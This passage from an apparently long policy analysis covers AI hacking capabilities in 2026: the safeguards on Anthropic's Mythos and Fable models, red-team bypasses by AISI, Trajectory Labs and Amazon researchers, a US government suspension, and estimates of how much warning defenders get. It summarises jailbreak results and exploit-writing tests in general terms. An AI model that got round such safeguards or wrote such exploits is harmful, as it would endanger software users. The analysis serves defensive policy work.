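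Skilled testers made more progress. Within a few hours, AISI found a way to get the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get it to carry out several harmful steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a whole long task. Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Trajectory Labs had developed its method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it.

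The 3/n rule cannot be used to set a limit on the risk of a universal bypass from 100,000 failed attempts, because attackers learn from each failure and only one attacker has to succeed and publish the method. Anthropic expects its defences to survive several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to last forever. It therefore stores all traffic on these models for 30 days to help detect new attacks, and aims to find and repair serious bypasses before criminals can use them widely.

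Anthropic also deliberately made the filter too strict, so that a bypass that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless or borderline requests. In its launch announcement, the company said that less than 5% of sessions trigger the safeguards and admitted that some of these are innocent. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older model, which made Fable 5 much less useful to scientists in those fields. Anthropic has since loosened the approach in some cases. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports that the later Claude Opus 5 uses the same kind of fallback for hacking but triggers it less often.

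### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

Three days after the launch, the US government forced Anthropic to use the last control on the list. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

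Officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic responded that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By its account, the bypass gave users access to a margin of harmless requests that Anthropic had deliberately blocked, but no new capabilities.

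Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

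The episode shows that a developer can switch off a hosted model within hours. This is a crude tool, because the order took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for as well as from potential attackers. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop all new releases, since every company's safeguards have them. That is a good argument against routine recalls. A short suspension is easier to defend while nobody knows whether a bypass is narrow or universal, but the government would need to explain its concern so that the developer could respond.

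An executive order of June 2 also called for a framework under which developers give US officials up to 30 days with a model before launch, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully impose it unless a statute allowed it.

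At the request of government officials, OpenAI limited its June 26 release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July 8 report that the administration had approved a broad launch, and calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". The think tank accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require the government to state its reasons publicly and to have courts review its decisions.

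Critics on the right have similar worries. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that later administrations will use any official control over releases as a political tool. It prefers to build on the voluntary testing that OpenAI and Anthropic have allowed since 2024. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Early access gives officials time to test a model and warn defenders, and they can do both without a secret power to decide who may sell it.

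### Defenders without access, and other objections

A restricted release protects people only if enough defenders have access to the model. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced hacking tools. By June it had given access to about 200 organisations, at most about one in a thousand of those that will need it. The others had to defend themselves with weaker models, and would be at a disadvantage if attackers obtained a model as capable as the restricted one before the restrictions ended.

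Anthropic has responded by giving users the results of the model's work without giving them control of the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a fixed kind of result, such as a suggested repair, so the user cannot ask the model to write an exploit. Many more people can benefit this way without getting the most dangerous permissions, though a list of flaws in a program is also useful to an attacker. One of these products, Claude Security, is for scanning code that the customer owns.

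Faster decisions on applications also help. Anthropic aims to decide on the lowest level of access within two days and on Red Team access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed those reviews. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) reported being blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon under an earlier version of the programme. One case is weak evidence about the average applicant's experience, especially in poorer countries, where a small team may lack the certificates that Anthropic asks for.

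Selective access also gives AI companies power over other businesses. Organisations spent two months lobbying for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and security firms that got it may be able to sell products their competitors can't match. Several of the launch partners are among the world's largest technology companies. Published criteria make the choice less arbitrary, but Anthropic still writes them and judges the applications. Involving the US government adds an outside check, but critics see political risks in its control over releases. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects, which would address this concern better than anything the company can do alone.

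Some observers suspect that companies call models "too dangerous to release" partly as advertising. Restricting access attracts publicity and lets a company sell its strongest models at high prices, and Axios pointed out that both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering selling shares to the public. Graham also acknowledged that Anthropic had never formally planned a general release of this version of Mythos, so saying the company "withheld" it overstates what the company gave up.

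A developer may have commercial motives for limiting access and still be right about the danger. AppSec Santa recounts that OpenAI criticised Anthropic's limits, then restricted its own hacking model to verified defenders on April 30. This is some evidence that both companies are concerned about the danger, although both could profit from the same sales strategy. Tests by outsiders are better evidence, and AISI's results for Mythos Preview support the claim of a large advance in hacking ability. Customers and governments should ask for such tests whenever a developer cites danger as its reason for limiting access.

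### Why open weights cannot be bounded afterwards

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of every term in the bound. Anyone with suitable computers can make as many attempts as they like, so $N$ has no upper limit. Users can remove a filter or train away the model's refusals, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss, so $b$ can fall to zero. $p_{\max}$ came from tests using the methods available at the time, but attackers can apply every later improvement in prompts, tools and fine-tuning to the same weights.

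Suppose attackers around the world make 10,000 attempts a month and $p_{\max}$ stays at 0.0003. The upper limit on expected successes is 3 after one month, 36 after a year and 180 after five years, and it keeps rising for as long as people use the model. If better tools raise the success rate tenfold, the limit rises by 30 a month from then on. The developer of a hosted model could stop the total from growing at any point by closing accounts.

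A developer of open-weight models therefore has to address the danger before release, either by removing hazardous training data or by showing that the model would not be dangerous even after an expert attacker had fine-tuned it. Both require knowing which abilities to look for. If the developer is unsure, it can first offer the model on its own servers, study how people use it, and publish the weights later. Waiting slows down researchers and small companies, and the developer still can't learn what future methods will get the model to do, but it can decide not to publish the weights if it finds a problem.

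## How much warning a developer can get

Restricting a model keeps its abilities from hostile users only until they can get the same abilities elsewhere, so a developer's warning time depends partly on its competitors. That time has two parts. The private period, $P$, runs from the first checkpoint that has the dangerous ability until outsiders get access to the model. The lag, $L$, runs from then until somebody offers a comparable model without effective safeguards. The developer controls the length of $P$ but has little control over $L$.

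Warning time runs from detection to the first day hostile users could exploit the ability. If the developer's restrictions hold, that day comes with the comparable model, so

$$W = P + L - D$$

where $D$ is the time the developer takes to detect the ability. Two jobs then use up the warning: confirming the finding, which takes time $C$, and repairing whatever is vulnerable, which takes time $R$. The remainder is the slack:

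$$S = W - C - R$$

If $S$ is negative, attackers have the ability before defenders have finished.

Safeguards for the developer's own model also take time, but they must be ready before the developer opens that model to the public. Unlike a rival's release, this is a date the developer can postpone if it is running late.

Keeping a model private for longer does not usually increase the warning time. If rivals will catch up on a certain date regardless, an extra month of $P$ takes a month from $L$. A later release does help if rivals learn from the released model, for example by training on its answers, because it slows them down. If somebody steals the weights on the first day the model has the ability, $P$ and $L$ both shrink to zero and the warning time is $-D$.

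### Mythos Preview from February to April

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and the company announced the model on April 7. The private period was therefore at least 42 days, and longer if some checkpoint had the ability before staff started using it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), published on the day of the announcement, describes what Anthropic had found "over the past month". If the company recognised the ability when that work began, in about the second week of March, it took around 11 days to detect the ability and around another 31 to confirm it.

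The clearest result came from repeating an earlier experiment with Mythos Preview. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, and Mozilla had since repaired them. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn these flaws into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control of the processor in 29 more attempts.

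In another test, the models tried to crash roughly a thousand open-source programs, running once at each of about 7,000 entry points. Carlini and colleagues graded the crashes from 1 to 5, where 5 means the attacker takes full control. Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten fully patched programs.

The model also found flaws nobody knew about, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. However, when it found a serious flaw in the software that separates customers' programs on shared cloud computers, it could not write an exploit for it.

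Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to do any of this, and attributes the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

### Two versions of one model

AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. The first version AISI received finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to a summary on daily.dev. A newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10. AISI reported that the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

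Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference well. If the two versions had been equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still have done this much better by chance about 18% of the time. On Cooling Tower, ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, so an earlier version might occasionally have finished it. The improvement is probably still real, because Epoch AI found a gap between an early version and the April one on its combined hacking index.

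The partners who got access in April received the stronger version. A developer that had tested only the early checkpoint would have thought the ability emerged later than it did and underestimated the model it was about to share.

### When other models caught up

Several models have a claim to being the first to match Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs about as well as the early version | Fewer than 24 |
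| June 9 | Anthropic opens Claude Fable 5 to the public, with hacking requests blocked | 63 |
| By June 23 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber beats Claude Mythos 5 on key benchmarks | 77 |
| About August 28 | Z.ai, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 143 |
| November | Moonshot AI, also Chinese, publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 208–237 |

Other American developers needed only weeks. The June result comes from Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But the open-weight models matter more than these companies' models, which did not end the lag because the companies run them on their own servers and can watch for misuse.

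Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, while giving selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past the safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They write in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

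Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the danger. But Lambert, who thinks others have exaggerated the risk of open models, also concludes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold.

The measurements are less clear. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an openly available model but still behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Its score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, is of little use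 for measuring the gap, because Epoch AI considers that benchmark essentially saturated.

GLM-5.3 seems able to write complete exploits without help, the ability that worried Anthropic, but it does so less reliably. That may not matter to an attacker who can try repeatedly, so August is a reasonable, if early, date for the end of the lag.

November is a safer date, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, had probably passed Mythos Preview by then. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither finished AISI's hardest one. Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. The first version of Mythos Preview completed more.

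### How the lag has changed

AISI measures the lag between closed and open-weight models by comparing the release dates of models that perform about equally well. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The low end comes from 70 short hacking tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The high end comes from tests on simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it had few networks to test on. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

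CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. It finished that assessment on July 8, which was 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. Defenders who wait for an official test will learn late that the lag is over.

AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict how soon open models would match an unusually large jump. Mythos Preview made such a jump, landing about seven months ahead of the trend. Open-weight developers would have taken that much longer to match it at their old pace, but they caught up in five to eight months. In December, AISI judged that the gap had broadly held.

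One reason may be that the last gains came quickly. GLM-5.3 came out 59 days after GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that it kept the same base model and got all its gains from post-training. Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise hacking tasks. Its announcement called the resulting skills "emergent", which is wrong if the word means that training did not target them. A developer that is catching up and knows an ability is possible can train for it directly, and so can reach it sooner than the trend suggests.

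Attackers also pay less once the lag ends. One long run on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse, but an attacker could buy about 71 runs with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

### Anthropic's forecasts

In April 2026, Logan Graham forecast that rivals would catch up in 6 to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. For companies in general this was much too slow, since OpenAI had a comparable model by June. Whether the forecast was right for open-weight models depends on which model counts as catching up. GLM-5.3 came more than a month before the forecast range began, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came one or two months into it. A defender who had planned for the middle of the range, April 2027, would have expected a comparable open-weight model four to seven months too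 late.

In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at this level would become widely available within 6 to 12 months, which meant late November at the earliest. Moonshot published its weights that same month. Both forecasts allowed too much time, which is more dangerous than allowing too little. A better plan would have used the short end of each range as the deadline.

### Repairs against the deadline

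When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. Anthropic has people check the most serious reports before sending them, so that maintainers aren't overwhelmed by false ones. It then keeps the details secret for up to 90 days, plus another 45.

Take a flaw that Anthropic reported on April 7. The 135 days ran out on August 20, about eight days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. In the formula, with $D$ and $C$ together filling the 42-day private period,

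$$S = (42 + 143) - 42 - 135 = 8 \text{ days}$$

With Kimi K3.1 Pro as the comparable model, the slack is 73 to 102 days. These figures assume that no hostile user gained access to Mythos Preview itself.

Only the earliest reports left even that much time to spare. Any flaw that Anthropic reported after about April 15 could still have been within its 135 days when GLM-5.3 came out. Maintainers would have had to repair about 70 flaws a day for 143 days to fix the more than 10,000 that Anthropic's partners found.

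The 135 days are a limit on secrecy, not a measurement of repair time, and many flaws take only a few days to repair. But a repair protects nobody until users install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing, by studying repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. In the attack the paper describes, opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. $R$ should therefore run until the update reaches users, and software makers can shorten it by publishing and delivering each repair at the same time.

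Defenders also don't need to repair every flaw before the deadline. They can start with the ones an attacker could most easily use, and the model can help them choose. Experts checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

### What was foreseeable

Models were already good at finding software flaws before Mythos Preview. Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox, and all of them were real. The security firm AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate the new model. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw in curl, and that curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it searched to "any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Mozilla judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers but said it had not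 found entirely new kinds of flaw.

The maintainer's observation is fair, but it concerns only half of an attack. An attacker must find a flaw and then exploit it:

$$P(\text{attack}) = P(\text{find}) \times P(\text{exploit})$$

Suppose a model finds a usable flaw in 80% of attempts and can exploit 0.5% of the flaws it finds. It then completes an attack in 0.4% of attempts. If its successor finds flaws at the same rate but can exploit 45% of them, it completes an attack in 36% of attempts. Someone who measured only how often the models found flaws would have seen no change. In the Firefox experiment, the number of working exploits rose about ninetyfold.

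A developer could have seen in advance that models were weakest at writing exploits, and that any large improvement there would let them both find vulnerabilities and exploit them. It could also have taken Opus 4.6's two successes seriously, because researchers can extrapolate from a success rate just above zero. In March, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". This was accurate, but staff had already started using its successor, so the statement would have misled readers who took it as a guide to the best existing models.

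One trend did point to rapid progress. Anthropic also measures how much money its models could steal in simulation by exploiting flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. The total doubled every 1.1 months before Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since. Mythos Preview could steal $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. But the latest version of the test has only 12 contracts, and a single valuable one can change the total a lot, so the trend would have been a poor basis for predicting attacks on browsers.

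A developer could therefore have foreseen the kind of danger but not when it would arrive. Opus 4.6 came out in February, at most 23 days before staff began using Mythos Preview, so even a developer that interpreted the signs correctly would have had little time to act.

### Months of notice, or none

The best evidence for precursors does not support the optimistic view that developers can get months of notice by watching for them. Even if Howe's rule for small networks held for a large model, it would give only about two weeks' notice of an ability that emerged on day 90 of training. Trend lines can give earlier notice, but Epoch AI's missed the date of Mythos Preview by about seven months. Anthropic's months of warning came from the lag.

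Pessimists expect faster research and secret internal use to remove even those months. The effect of faster research depends on which developers speed up. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 8 points on a general index of ability since January 2026, or about four months, which implies progress of roughly 2 points a month. If everyone moved twice as fast and the gap stayed at 8 points, the lag would fall to two months. If only the leading companies sped up, the gap in points would widen, and followers at the old pace would take longer to match any level the leaders had reached. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled therefore points to a shorter lag only if open-weight developers can speed up as well. Z.ai's two-month jump suggests that they can, at least for skills they train for.

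Secret use affects defenders more than the developer. If Anthropic had told nobody about the model's hacking skills until its public launch on June 9, defenders would have had 80 days of warning before GLM-5.3 instead of 143. Existing rules might not have helped them, because a 42-day private period can fall entirely between two of the risk summaries that California requires every three months.

Warning times are getting shorter, as the pessimists say, but the events of 2026 do not show that warning has disappeared. Anthropic detected the ability before any outsider had the model, and defenders had between five and eight months before an equivalent was available to anyone. This depended on Anthropic looking for the ability early and choosing to tell people what it found, and the next developer doesn't have to do either.

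### Using the lag to adapt

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued for planning around the lag. Once one company has built a model with some ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly and more groups can do so. Stopping them all would take increasingly intrusive controls over computing and research, and would probably still fail. Toner proposes that society use the time before an ability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to strengthen its defences against that ability. AISI also describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

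The proposal fits hacking well, because defenders can use the same model to find the flaws that attackers will look for. It also gives restricted access a purpose even if the restrictions are temporary. Anthropic's partners had a head start of several months, and how well they used it matters more than whether Anthropic could have extended it by a few weeks.

The first real test came after August. In early autumn, Lambert argued that the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible harm, and that an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine. By October 30 he was less confident. People were calling the month "Black October" because of a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab, and emergency responders were reportedly under strain. Lambert still expects a period of expensive repairs more than a collapse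 of public services, partly because an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for instance, an attacker must also get the victim to visit a particular website.

The quiet weeks after August are weak evidence about how an open release in April would have gone. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent more than four months repairing software with the help of Mythos Preview and its successors. If that work is why little happened, the lag prevented harm, and a release in April would have gone worse. The later wave of discoveries is also ambiguous, since the count includes flaws that defenders found and reported as well as flaws that attackers used.

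Adaptation works only if the defence can be put in place before the lag ends. Large software companies can send a repair to most of their users within days, but a hospital or water company with old equipment may need years to replace it. Such organisations can use the lag mainly to disconnect or isolate the equipment they cannot repair.

### Ranges for hacking and biology

Evidence from 2026 allows a rough estimate of how much warning a leading developer can expect of its models' next large jump in hacking ability. The estimates in the biology column depend far more on assumptions.

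| Period, in months | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Private period, $P$ | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Lag, $L$ | 4 to 7 | 3 to 7 |
| Detection, $D$ | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| **Warning time, $W$** | **4 to 8.5** | **3 to 8.5** |
| Confirmation, $C$ | 1 | 1 to 9 |
| Repair, $R$ | 3 to 4.5 | 12 |
| **Slack, $S$** | **−1.5 to 4.5** | **−18 to −4.5** |

For hacking, the private period and the detection time come from one case, Mythos Preview. The lag comes from AISI's July estimate, and the repair time comes from Anthropic's disclosure limits. The estimate of the slack assumes that the developer tests for the ability promptly, that nobody steals the model, and that the developer's own restrictions hold until a rival catches up. It also assumes that defenders learn of the danger as soon as the developer confirms it. If updates are installed slowly, the slack would fall towards the lower end of the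 estimated range or below it.

The estimate of the lag for biology rests mainly on one comparison. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Confirmation takes about a month if the developer acts on written tests, and perhaps nine months if it waits for a laboratory trial. The twelve months for repair are a guess at how long it would take to extend the screening of orders for genetic material and stock up on protective equipment, and vaccines for a new threat could take longer.

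A lack of laboratory skill may still delay attackers after they have the model. That would give defenders time that is not included in the table, but a developer cannot rely on this delay with a stronger model. Because slack is negative across the whole range, work on biological defences has to start before any model is known to be dangerous. A developer that waits for a trial before adding safeguards could use up the entire warning time.

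If both leaders and followers progressed twice as fast, the lag for hacking would fall to between 2 and 3.5 months. The warning time would then be 2 to 5 months. The slack would be between −3.5 months and 1 month, unless defenders also learned to repair software faster.
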